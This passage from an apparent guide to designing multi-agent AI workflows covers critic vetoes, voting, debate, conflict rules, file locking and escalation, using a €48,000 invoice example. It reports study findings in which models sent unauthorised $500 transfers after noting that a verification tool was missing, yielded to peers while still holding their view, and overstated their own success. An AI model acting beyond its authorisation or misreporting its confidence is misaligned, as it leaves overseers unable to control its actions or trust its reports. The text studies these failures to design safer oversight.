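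Crews spoke up less in the accidents where others listened poorly, although listening explained only about 4% of the variation. Noort and colleagues also report that junior crew were listened to less well than captains. That result is less certain, because the test statistic they report would normally give a p-value of about 0.25, not the 0.002 they give. Eighty-two of the accidents happened even though the crew responded well to every warning. Some warnings came too late, and some faults could not be fixed in the air.

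In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) looked more closely at the replies in 45 flight-deck transcripts. They conclude that effective listeners act on a concern or work out what it means, while ineffective ones dismiss it or respond only as a formality. The orchestrator should apply the same standard to a required reply. If the checking agent asks where the account number came from and the intake agent answers "Noted, thank you", the question stays open.

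### A team of rivals

Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a system that gives critics real power. Their company, Isotopes AI, uses it for financial analysis. It has more than 50 specialised agents, and the planner picks a team for each request. The work then goes through these steps:

1. The planner divides the request into steps and writes down the criteria that the finished work must meet.
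2. The user approves the plan and the criteria. Nothing runs before that.
3. Writing agents produce code, and executing agents run it on the data.
4. Critics compare the result with the criteria. Each critic can reject the work on its own within its field, such as code, charts or fit with the user's request.
5. Rejected work goes back to the inner team that produced it, which tries again under the same plan.
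6. If the critics keep rejecting it, the user has to reconsider the plan. A policy violation goes to the user at once, and contradictory rejections go to a human reviewer.

A writer can't approve its own work, even if the work passes automated tests. Writers and critics run on models from different companies, and writers start with a cheap model that the system upgrades only after a rejection. The criteria matter as much as the veto because they are set before anyone has seen the result and limit what a critic can object to.

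The managing agents see only the approved version, not the rejected drafts. This keeps their context short but hides repeated rejections, which are a useful warning. A payment agent might reasonably be more suspicious of a record that passed on its fifth attempt than of one that passed on its first, so the handoff should at least state the number of attempts.

In one of their test cases, which is close to the invoice workflow, the system had to match nine PDF invoices from three suppliers with a company's recorded expenses. Its code critic found that the extracted data lacked invoice numbers for one supplier, issue dates for another and dollar totals for the third. The inner team needed four attempts for the first supplier and two for each of the others. Without the critic, the later steps would have run normally on tables with empty fields.

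The main results come from 522 sessions with customers:

| What happened | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Work passed without a rejection | 130 |
| Accepted after the code critic sent it back | 337 |
| Accepted after the chart critic sent it back | 7 |
| Accepted after the final output critic sent it back | 7 |
| Rejected by the user | 41 |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report this as a success rate of 92.1%. It means only that users didn't reject the result, and a user who trusts the system may not notice a wrong total. They also count all 392 sessions outside the first row as errors that the system had to catch, although nobody checked whether the critics' rejections were justified. Many of the faults the code critic found were syntax errors or wrong calls to other software. A program can often detect those by running the code, so the 337 sessions are weak evidence of good judgement.

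The comparison used a version of the nine-invoice task with a known $40 discrepancy. A single agent using a leading company's model found the discrepancy in 6 of 10 trials, and the team found it in 18 of 20. If both were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the team's favour would appear by chance about 8% of the time. Besides having critics, the team differed from the single agent in many ways, including its planning, choice of models and number of attempts, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the veto. The team took 4.2 minutes on average, while the single agent took one to two.

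In the 392 sessions with a rejection, extra attempts accounted for 38.6% of what customers paid and 21.8% of the processing time. This overhead is modest for a task like making a €48,000 payment but high for sorting the post.

### Critics that miss the fault or give way

The final output critic rescued only seven of the 48 sessions that still had a problem after the other critics had finished. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say the remaining faults depended on information the system didn't have, such as what a user meant by an ambiguous request, and conclude that automated checking reaches a ceiling at about 93%. Results from one system can't establish a general ceiling, but the explanation is plausible, and another critic with the same information would probably miss the same faults.

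An agent that checks its own work may do more harm than good. In one test, a single agent asked to verify five correct answers changed three of them to wrong ones. That is a tiny sample, but in larger tests, debates between agents have also turned correct answers into wrong ones.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had teams of three agents answer questions, then read each other's reasoning and revise their answers over two rounds. The majority vote after the debate was less accurate than the vote on the first answers in 21 of 30 combinations of team and question set, including all ten on common-sense questions. One team of weaker models fell from 40% to 28% on a general knowledge test. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error, and accuracy on school maths more often improved. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the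 losses is weak evidence about current agents.

Small models also gave in when judging answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), three agents debated whether an answer was right. When they disagreed at first, opposing arguments swayed the correct agent in 35–40% of cases. Mixing models from different families didn't prevent this, and the best mixed team scored 84.5%, while its strongest member alone scored 87.8%.

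Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (May 2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. They changed only the arrangement of the agents and kept the model, tools and basic instructions the same. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The averaged forecasts of three independent agents scored 0.159 and cost $0.10 per question. Agents that criticised each other's forecasts scored 0.170 and cost $0.23 per question.

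The gap in accuracy isn't statistically significant, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming it would take about 1,900 to 2,500 questions. The gap in cost is clear. On one question about the price of crude oil, the independent agents gave a 58% probability to an event that did happen, while the agents under peer critique ended at 12%. The researchers call this the collapse of a minority view, but these figures are final answers and don't show whether any agent in the debate started with the right answer.

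Peer critique could add little in this test, because every critic ran on the same model and had the same information as the agent it criticised. Critics appear much more effective when researchers plant the errors. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and others in which agents that challenged or inspected each other's work recovered up to 96.4% of the errors made by deliberately faulty agents. A planted error may be one the critic's own model would never make, so it is easier to spot than a misconception both agents share.

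An agent may give way without being persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had yielded to a majority and found that they still represented their original premise. If the checking agent objects and then writes "agreed" after two other agents contradict it, the workflow shouldn't treat the objection as answered.

### The critic that always objects

A critic that rejects everything never misses a fault, but it gives no information. Suppose 20 of 1,000 invoice records contain a fault, and compare three invented critics:

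| Critic | Faulty records rejected | Sound records rejected | Rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 16 of 20 | 29 of 980 | 36% |
| Nervous | 19 of 20 | 294 of 980 | 6% |
| Always objects | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 2% |

A record has a 2% chance of being faulty before any critic looks at it. A rejection by the critic that always objects leaves that chance unchanged, while a rejection by the selective critic raises it to 36%. The nervous critic finds three more faults than the selective one but raises 265 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile for comments, which take almost no effort to handle, but hardly for vetoes, which the finance manager has to clear.

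False rejections also add up when every critic has a veto. If three critics each independently reject 10% of sound records, 27% of sound records go back at least once (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't measure false rejections. They argue that the problem corrects itself, because later attempts move towards approval. But an approved version can be worse than the one the critic wrongly rejected, as when the intake agent restores the old account number to end a dispute. In their data, 109 sessions needed six or more extra attempts and accounted for 68% of repair costs. Nobody knows how many of those sessions involved hard tasks and how many had an unreasonable critic.

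A company can limit this by tying each rejection to a criterion set before the work began. When the record comes back, the critic must first report whether the earlier fault is fixed, and any new complaint is treated as a separate challenge that needs its own evidence. The company can test the critic with sample cases, as it can with human reviewers, but these should include sound records as well as faulty ones so that it can count false rejections.

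### What makes a challenge informative?

The critic should have evidence that the author didn't supply. If the checking agent reads only the intake agent's summary, it can find contradictions there but can't tell whether the summary matches the email. It needs the original invoice, the supplier's old file and, for the new account, the result of the phone call. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a bet about an American football game in which four arrangements of agents answered 50% because they had no evidence. The fifth, in which each agent built on the previous one's analysis, answered 25%, and the event happened. A critic should therefore be able to reply "no evidence either way", and later agents shouldn't read that as approval.

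Using a different model helps, though nobody knows by how much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. This doesn't prove that the models share blind spots, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even without any contact. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can nearly disappear when analysts choose another baseline for independence, such as one that allows for some questions being harder. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite a test on 78 cases in which requiring two models to agree raised precision from 73.1% to 93.9%, and adding a third raised it only to 95.6%.

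A different tool may work better than a different model. A short program that compares the account number with the one on file will flag every change, however convincing the email is, but it can't determine whether the change is genuine.

The checking agent should record its verdict and reasons before it sees the other critics' views. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and others, who found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answers when both used the same method of combining answers, so the workflow probably loses little by keeping critics apart at first. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) proposes a looser separation in which a trained program decides which peers each agent consults. If the checking agent later withdraws its objection, it should have to name the new fact that changed its mind.

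Finally, agents shouldn't be rewarded for agreeing, and letting them stop once they agree can act as a reward. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also tested an arrangement that let agents finish early once their forecasts were within five percentage points of each other. It had the worst score of the five, 0.181. When forecasting whether an actress would get an award nomination, these agents converged on 35%, while the other four arrangements produced forecasts of 83% to 87%. She was nominated. An orchestrator that closes a task as soon as nobody objects creates similar pressure to agree.

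Rerunning the checking agent on an unchanged record until one run approves can also produce agreement. The first objection should therefore stand until somebody supplies the evidence that clears it, even if later runs approve the record. When two critics with good evidence still reach opposite conclusions, the workflow needs a rule for choosing between them.

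## Who decides when agents disagree?

Suppose the checking agent recommends holding the €48,000 payment, while another agent, which tracks due dates, recommends sending it today. The right way to choose between them depends on whether they disagree about a fact, such as who holds the new account, or agree on the facts but disagree about what to do. Agents can also interfere with each other's use of a shared resource, such as the supplier's file, without disagreeing.

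### Three kinds of conflict

A conflict about facts has a right answer. If one agent reads the amount on an invoice as €48,000 and another reads it as €84,000, the workflow should use evidence to settle the conflict, regardless of which agent is senior. Averaging the two amounts would be worse than choosing either, because €66,000 is wrong whichever agent is right.

Agents can know all the facts and still disagree about what to do. Suppose the supplier offers a 2% discount, worth €960, for payment by Friday, but the company wants to keep its cash until the end of the month. No document shows whether the discount or the cash matters more, so somebody with authority has to decide, either in advance or on the day.

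A conflict over a shared resource is a problem of timing. The intake agent opens the supplier's file to update a phone number while the checking agent has it open to add a warning about the account. If each saves its own copy of the whole file, the later save deletes the earlier change. Both changes were correct, so the workflow needs a rule about when agents can read and write the file.

Agents that disagree about what to do sometimes actually disagree about a fact. For example, one agent may want to pay an account and another to hold the payment, even though both would pay if they knew the account was genuine and hold if they knew it was forged. The orchestrator can ask each agent which fact would change its decision. If both name the same one, the workflow should check that fact.

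### Seven rules

| Rule | Who or what decides | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The agent or person with more authority | Speed matters, and the senior party has seen all the evidence |
| Fixed priority | A list, made in advance, of which goal comes first | A recurring conflict that the designer foresaw |
| Majority vote | The answer most agents give | A fact with few possible answers, and agents that make different mistakes |
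| Judging agent | One agent that compares the answers | Long answers that a program can't count, with the sources at hand |
| External test | A program, a document or a phone call | A fact that something outside the agents can confirm |
| Negotiation | The agents, by finding an outcome they all accept | A conflict about action in which they care about different things |
| Referral to a person | Somebody responsible for the result | A rare and costly choice between goals that nobody has ranked |

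A binding condition takes priority over all seven rules. If company policy forbids paying an unconfirmed account, a three-to-one vote to pay doesn't confirm the account. The workflow should first remove every forbidden option and then apply the rule to the rest. Here that rules out releasing the money, but the agents may still vote on whether to ring the supplier today or tomorrow.

Letting the highest-ranked agent decide is quick, but that agent can be the one that knows least. For example, the orchestrator may outrank the checking agent without having read the supplier's email. A fixed priority order avoids this by ranking goals instead of agents, such as legal deadlines before discounts and discounts before keeping cash. It fails when the conflicting goals are ranked equally or when one of them is missing from the list.

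Votes can tie too, so they need a tie-breaking rule. In *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026), three models vote on product searches, and if all three disagree, the system takes the answer with the highest average confidence. That is sensible for an online shop, but a good forgery can make agents confident, so a tie about a payment should trigger the action that does the least harm if it's wrong, which is to hold the money.

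Negotiation works when an agreement can meet each agent's main priority. If the checking agent's priority is a phone call to verify the account and the other agent's is the discount, they can agree to call today and pay on Thursday. Paying half now would be a bad compromise because it would send €24,000 to an unverified account and still lose the discount, which requires full payment by Friday. Agents should therefore state their constraints before they bargain, and a program should check the outcome against each constraint.

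### What a majority vote adds

Suppose three agents each judge a fact correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently.

```
all three right:     0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8        = 51.2%
exactly two right:   3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2    = 38.4%
majority right:                               89.6%
```

If three agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 10.4%. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time, and the company has paid for three agents without gaining any accuracy over one. If mistakes always come in pairs, so that exactly two agents are wrong on 30% of the questions, each agent can still have a 20% error rate, but the majority is wrong 30% of the time. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a general limit: a majority's error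 rate is never more than double the average member's.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how independent real models' errors are. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. For each pair of voters, they estimated a correlation, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Repeated samples from a single model had a median correlation of 1.00, so a vote among three of them added almost nothing. Pairs of models from different families averaged about 0.6.

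They also derive the error that remains in an unlimited panel of equally good, equally correlated agents:

```
error = Φ( −Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ )

p   probability that one agent is right
ρ   correlation
Φ   cumulative normal distribution
```

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, even an unlimited panel of agents would be wrong about 14% of the time, more often than a panel of three independent ones. Choosing models from different companies may not solve this, because Li and Hai couldn't confirm that models from the same family share more errors on bad cases once they adjusted for ability and task. Testing the models on past invoices to see which ones go wrong together is safer.

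A vote doesn't have to follow the majority. Suppose each of three independent agents approves 80% of genuine invoices and 20% of forged ones.

| Approvals needed | Genuine invoices paid | Forged invoices paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 0.8% |

A company that would lose €48,000 on a forgery but only some time on a wrongly held invoice should probably require all three agents to approve. Li and Hai prove that the best threshold gets stricter as false approvals get more expensive. On held-out test cases, choosing the threshold by cost reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority, and also accounting for correlation between agents brought the reduction to 15.7%. But unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it seems if agents err together more often on bad cases than on good ones, as they might when a well-made forgery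 convinces all of them.

### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make a much stronger claim for voting. Their system, from the company Lyzr, splits a job into small steps and gives each step to five agents running on cheap models. A program groups similar answers, and the largest group wins. If too few agents agree, the system adds more, up to 13. Patel and colleagues report that this reduces the error rate per step from 5% to 0.11% with five agents, and to 3.4 per million with up to 13, which is the target of the manufacturing quality standard Six Sigma.

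These are calculations, although the paper presents them as results from three business uses, including invoice checking. According to an appendix, the error rates follow directly from the formula for independent votes. The formula does give 0.116% for five agents, but it gives about 1.0 per million for 13, so the paper's figure of 3.4 per million is just the target.

The paper also has a formula for agents whose errors are correlated:

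```
error = (1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ × (error of one agent)
```

Patel and colleagues put the correlation between different model families at 0.08, using a different measure from Li and Hai's. With 13 agents, their formula gives 0.08 × 5%, or about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the claimed rate. Eleven agents miss the target even with independent errors, which contradicts their conclusion that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. Solving the formula for 13 agents gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

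An error rate of 0.4% would still be a big improvement on 5%, if the correlation is really that low. But most of the gain comes from the first five agents, which already reach 0.5%.

The argument also assumes that agents rarely give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not be used to identify which one.

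Grouping answers by similarity adds another risk for payments. It correctly treats "$5M" and "5 million" as the same answer, but it may also match two account numbers that differ by one digit. A vote on an account number should require an exact match.

### Voting or debate?

Agents can discuss a question before they vote on it. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separated the benefit of having several answers from the benefit of discussing them, and found that voting alone accounts for most of the improvement. Over seven sets of questions, a small model averaged 72.1% accuracy on its own and 76.9% with a vote among several copies, while a second model rose from 62.0% to 72.4%. The first model improved from 81.4% to 99.0% on one set but only from 47.7% to 48.7% on another. A likely reason is that voting cancels out random errors but not misconceptions that the copies share.

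Larger models may benefit more from negotiation. *L-MAD* (2026) compared having agents vote on legal questions with having them negotiate until they agree. Voting did better with models of around 8 billion parameters, which tended to adopt the first or dominant view. Negotiation generally did better with models of 30 billion or more.

That doesn't fit well with the forecasting experiment by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, where a far stronger model did worst when its agents had to converge. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the discrepancy may not be real. If it is, the reason may be that lawyers' arguments can be checked against a text, while the forecasting agents had no web search and little information to share. For a dispute about an invoice, independent votes are the better starting point, and discussion is worth adding when the agents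 hold different documents.

### A judge who reads only the arguments

A judging agent is useful when a program can't count the answers, as with two long explanations of why an invoice doesn't match its order. But it may add little where averaging works. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also tested an orchestrator that passed each question to three specialists and combined their answers itself. Its score of 0.162 was practically the same as the 0.159 from averaging three independent forecasts (lower is better), but it cost three times as much.

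The judge may reward good writing. A forged email gives the payment agent material for a full explanation, including the new bank's name, the date of the move and a letter from the "supplier". The checking agent can only write that nobody has confirmed these details. A judge that looks for the more complete answer will choose the payment agent's, which relies on the forgery. The judge may also favour an answer because it resembles what the judge's own model would have written.

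A workflow can reduce these risks by hiding from the judge which agent wrote each answer and by showing it the answers in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, it should count as a tie. The judge can also look for the exact point where the two explanations diverge, so that a test can settle the disagreement. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining whether the reasoning behind each answer is valid instead of counting answers.

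### When the deciding fact is missing

No vote or judge can supply a fact that none of the agents has. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested this with 40 logs in which three teams repeatedly changed and restored a shared setting. An agent had to name the current version, but the last entry was hidden, and three versions were equally possible. With more reasoning, the agent got 12 to 17 right, a planner with a verifier got 13, and a majority vote of five samples got 13 of 39. None of these was significantly better than guessing. The agent solved all 40 when one sentence stated the current version or a tool let it read the hidden entry.

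A second experiment with 80 new logs gave the same result for two other models. In 76 of the 80 cases, the weaker model assumed that the hidden event had changed nothing, which was always wrong.

Heng proves that an agent can guarantee a valid action only if the same action is valid in every situation that fits what it sees. For example, an emailed change to a supplier's account number may be genuine or forged. Paying is right only if the change is genuine, but holding the money and phoning the supplier is acceptable in both cases. The workflow should therefore hold the money and phone the supplier, however many agents believe the email.

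### Locks, version checks and merges

If a workflow has no rule for a shared file, the last save usually overwrites the earlier ones. *S-Bus* (2026) had four agents write to the same record at once, and changes silently disappeared in all 20 trials. In the supplier's file, the lost change could be the warning about the account.

A lock prevents this by reserving the file. An agent takes the lock before it reads, and the others wait until it has saved. This suits short tasks on files that many agents need. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that an agent may work for hours or even days, blocking the others the whole time. Locks can also cause deadlocks. But an agent that fails to get a lock can stop before it does any expensive work, so *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks where wasting a model call is worse than missing a chance to collaborate.

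Version checks let everybody work and catch the conflict at the end:

1. The supplier's file has a version number, say 7, and an agent that reads the file also gets the number.
2. When the agent wants to save, it states which version it read.
3. If the file is still at version 7, the system saves the change and sets the number to 8, in one step that no other agent can interrupt.
4. If the file has already moved on, the system refuses, and the agent has to look again.

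*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that, when it refuses an agent's edit, sends the agent the current text and a list of what has changed. The system then briefly reserves the file for that agent, because otherwise two agents could keep invalidating each other's work. Version checks work best when agents seldom need the same file.

The check has to cover everything the agent relied on, including files it doesn't change. Suppose the payment agent reads the account number at nine and pays at noon. It writes only to the list of payments, so checking that list won't show that the account number has changed. In Heng's simulation of customer support for a phone company, when a fact changed after the agent had read it, checks of company policy let the outdated action through in all ten cases. Checking that every version the agent had read was still current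 stopped all ten.

An agent that only reads data can also do damage because it never saves anything that the system could check. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* found that such agents passed on outdated facts in 3% of sessions despite version checks. A handoff should therefore include the version numbers of the data behind its conclusions. *CoAgent* proposes letting the model dismiss harmless changes, such as a new line in a log. That saves work, but a program should treat every change to an account number as a conflict.

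The third method is merging, in which each agent edits its own copy and a program combines them. It works best on independent parts of a large project. Programmers do this with Git, which reports a conflict when two edits touch the same lines. A merge without conflicts can still be wrong. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one agent speeds up a price service by keeping recent prices in memory, and changes the update function to clear them. Another agent adds a second way to update prices, which doesn't clear the stored ones. Both edits work alone and merge cleanly, but after a price drops from 100 to 80, the service still returns 100.

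Xia and colleagues measured the problem with 36 tasks built from functions in Django, a toolkit for building websites. In each task, one edit changed how a function worked while an agent that couldn't see the edit wrote code that used the function. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short, accurate description of the finished change, 82% of the runs recovered. On 417 pairs of real changes that people had already reviewed, only 1 of 834 runs showed the problem. Development and review had probably removed the conflicts, so we can't infer from either figure how often they occur in new work.

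Xia and colleagues first found many more failures in the real pairs, but most came from errors in their grading. They had tested each separate version with only its own edit's tests, but the merged version with both sets. A company should run both sets on every version, or it will blame the merge for faults that one edit already had.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tries three ways of merging, the last of which uses a model to resolve conflicts, and counts a success if any of them passes. Its results are therefore the best that merging could achieve, and a company that uses only one method should expect lower scores.

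### Right at every step and wrong in total

Agents can also break a shared limit that none of them exceeds alone, which is why payments have to be deducted from a single balance. Heng tested teams of three agents that shared a limit of 20 commands. In five runs, ordinary teams used between 57 and 72. Showing them the current count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit. When a program kept the count and refused the 21st command, every team stopped at 20. Giving each role a fixed share, 14 and 6, also kept teams within the limit.

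The test covered one model and five runs per version, but the remedy needs few resources and doesn't depend on the agents' judgement. The program does have to count the commands themselves. In an earlier trial it tracked an internal tally instead, and made no difference.

Checking every pair of agents isn't always enough to find a conflict. Suppose the purchasing system lists Meyer GmbH and Meyer Logistik as two suppliers. One agent matches Meyer GmbH to "Meyer" in the bank's records, another matches that entry to "Meyer Hamburg" in the tax files, and a third matches "Meyer Hamburg" to Meyer Logistik. Each match is plausible, but together they treat the two suppliers as one, and a payment meant for Meyer GmbH can go to Meyer Logistik.

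Heng gave agents similar matching tasks, with each agent seeing only one pair of lists. Hidden mix-ups remained in 9 of 40 tasks. Checking each pair separately found none of them, but checking the whole network found all nine. Repairing them was harder. The agents deleted 47 matches to do it, and the overall quality of the matching fell slightly.

Pairwise checks are enough when the connections between agents contain no loops. The company can avoid loops by having all three agents match their records to one central list of suppliers, where Meyer GmbH and Meyer Logistik have different numbers.

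## When should a decision be passed up, and to whom?

A dispute that neither evidence nor a fixed priority can settle has to go to a person. Even without a dispute, an agent may face a decision it shouldn't make, for example because it can't read an invoice or isn't authorized to pay it. Escalation covers all these cases, and the designer has to decide what triggers it and who receives the decision.

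### Another agent or a person?

An agent should escalate to a more capable agent when it lacks the ability to do the task, and to a person when the decision involves risk or judgement. If the intake agent can't read an invoice in Portuguese, it should pass the invoice to an agent that can, without involving the finance manager. The new account on the €48,000 invoice does go to the finance manager, because she is accountable for any loss and can arrange the phone call to the supplier.

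A single trigger such as "escalate when unsure" would either send the finance manager the Portuguese invoices as well as the suspicious ones, or send the forged email to a stronger model that knows no more about who holds the account. AWS therefore recommends logging each type of trigger separately, so that a company can see which one sends work to the wrong place.

Some invoices need both routes. If a Portuguese invoice also has a new account number, the translating agent can work on the text while the payment stays on hold for the finance manager. When a step fails, Tomašev and colleagues would let another agent retry it automatically if its effects can be undone. After a failure in an irreversible, critical task, they would end the task or bring in a person.

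### Six triggers

| Trigger | Can a fixed rule detect it? | Who should receive the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Partly: a program can see that a tool or language is missing, but not that the agent has misunderstood | An agent with that skill |
| Missing authority | Yes, by checking permissions before the action | Whoever holds the authority |
| High stakes | Mostly, by amount and type of action; unusual harm takes judgement | The person who answers for the loss |
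| Low confidence | No, the agent has to judge, although a program can apply a threshold | Depends on what the agent lacks |
| Exhausted retries | Yes, by counting | An agent with a different tool, or a person |
| Unresolved conflict | Partly: a program can compare two amounts, but not two readings of a contract | The owner of the rule or goal in dispute |

A designer can often replace an agent's judgement with a rule by checking for problems where they start. Oracle A-Team, an engineering blog from the software company Oracle, recommends a check right after each step that introduces uncertainty. After an agent reads an invoice, a program can test whether the line items add up to the total. After a supplier search, it can count the matches and treat none, one and several differently, so the agent doesn't have to notice that a name like "Meyer" is ambiguous.

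In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents notice such problems themselves. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but a single changed detail in the other means it should refuse or ask. An agent passes only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs.

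The average pass rate was 61% when a tool was missing or broken, 46% when an action could do disproportionate harm, 40% when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting, and 33% when the instructions contradicted each other. Agents were no more careful when a task involved changing data, correctly holding back in 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report.

The agents often went ahead even though they had been shown the problem. When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown it to the agent. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing and then sent unauthorised transfers of $500. A language model generated the tasks, but human annotators judged 94% to 98% of a sample to be well designed. Each agent tried each task only once. These results are a good reason to let a program detect high stakes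 and missing authority.

Newer models aren't reliably better at this. Across generations, Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by holding back more accurately, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back.

### How sure must the agent be?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold that minimises expected cost:

```
escalate if  p < 1 − c / L

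p   probability that the agent's decision is right
c   cost of asking a person
L   loss if the agent acts and is wrong
```

This is the earlier rule for approvals, assuming the reviewer never makes a mistake. If asking costs €30, an agent handling a €120 invoice should escalate when it is less than 75% sure. For the €48,000 invoice, the threshold is 99.94%. A company can hardly verify a claim that precise, because it would need about 4,800 similar payments without an error to support it at 95% confidence. For this invoice, requiring a phone call when the account has changed is therefore safer than any confidence threshold. Thresholds are more useful for small decisions, where the company can collect enough cases to test them.

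Models also apply very different escalation thresholds if nobody sets one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, and two other models escalated so often that the estimate exceeded 100%. A company that replaces one model with another from the same family could therefore see its escalations multiply or nearly disappear without changing any rules.

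Stating the costs helped, especially when the model also reasoned at greater length. With both changes, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 87.1% of cases instead of 64.7%, and Qwen3.5-9B in 78.8% instead of 62.0%. The researchers then trained the Qwen model to work out the expected cost explicitly, and it chose almost perfectly when its instructions included the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. An ordinary program can do the arithmetic, so the difficult part is estimating p.

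### What is an agent's confidence worth?

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate the chance that finished work on each of 100 difficult programming tasks was correct. The estimating agent ran on the same model as the agent that had done the work. The last column below shows how often a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is no better than chance.

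| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Success ranked above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

A company can correct an agent's average overconfidence by recalibrating its estimates. If logs show that the agent is right in 35% of the cases where its confidence estimate is 73%, the workflow can treat "73%" as 35%. But recalibration doesn't help separate likely successes from likely failures. If both get nearly the same estimates, almost every task ends up with a number near 35%, which is accurate on average but of little use for choosing which tasks to escalate.

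Falling confidence during a run was no better as a trigger for escalation. Confidence fell as the work progressed in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. For all three models, confidence estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewing agent.

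Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. It gave at least a 70% chance of success to 45% of failed tasks, down from 72%, but each review cost about twice as much. With GPT, the instruction lowered all estimates by about the same amount, so recalibration would have worked as well. With Claude and Gemini, it lowered estimates for failures more than those for successes, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference.

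A model's confidence may be more informative for easier work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success on 1,140 short programming tasks, but most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that stated confidence can rank cases but needs recalibration before it can be used as a probability.

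Training can improve the ranking too. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a small model in simulated text environments by rewarding it when its confidence matched its results. The model learned to recognise early which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. That would be enough to send invoices with a difficult layout to a stronger agent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out when a cheap model should hand over to a stronger one, and proves that the benefit depends on how well calibrated the cheap model is. The paper's evidence comes mainly from simulations.

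An agent's confidence is a reasonable basis for routing work between agents, because a wrong guess there usually wastes only some computing time. Before a payment, confidence should be able to add a stop but never remove one, just like a reviewing agent's opinion.

### Do agents ask in time?

An agent that doubts its answer still has to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks, each altered so that three to five necessary details are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about those details. The results below are for the database tasks, and a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

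| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
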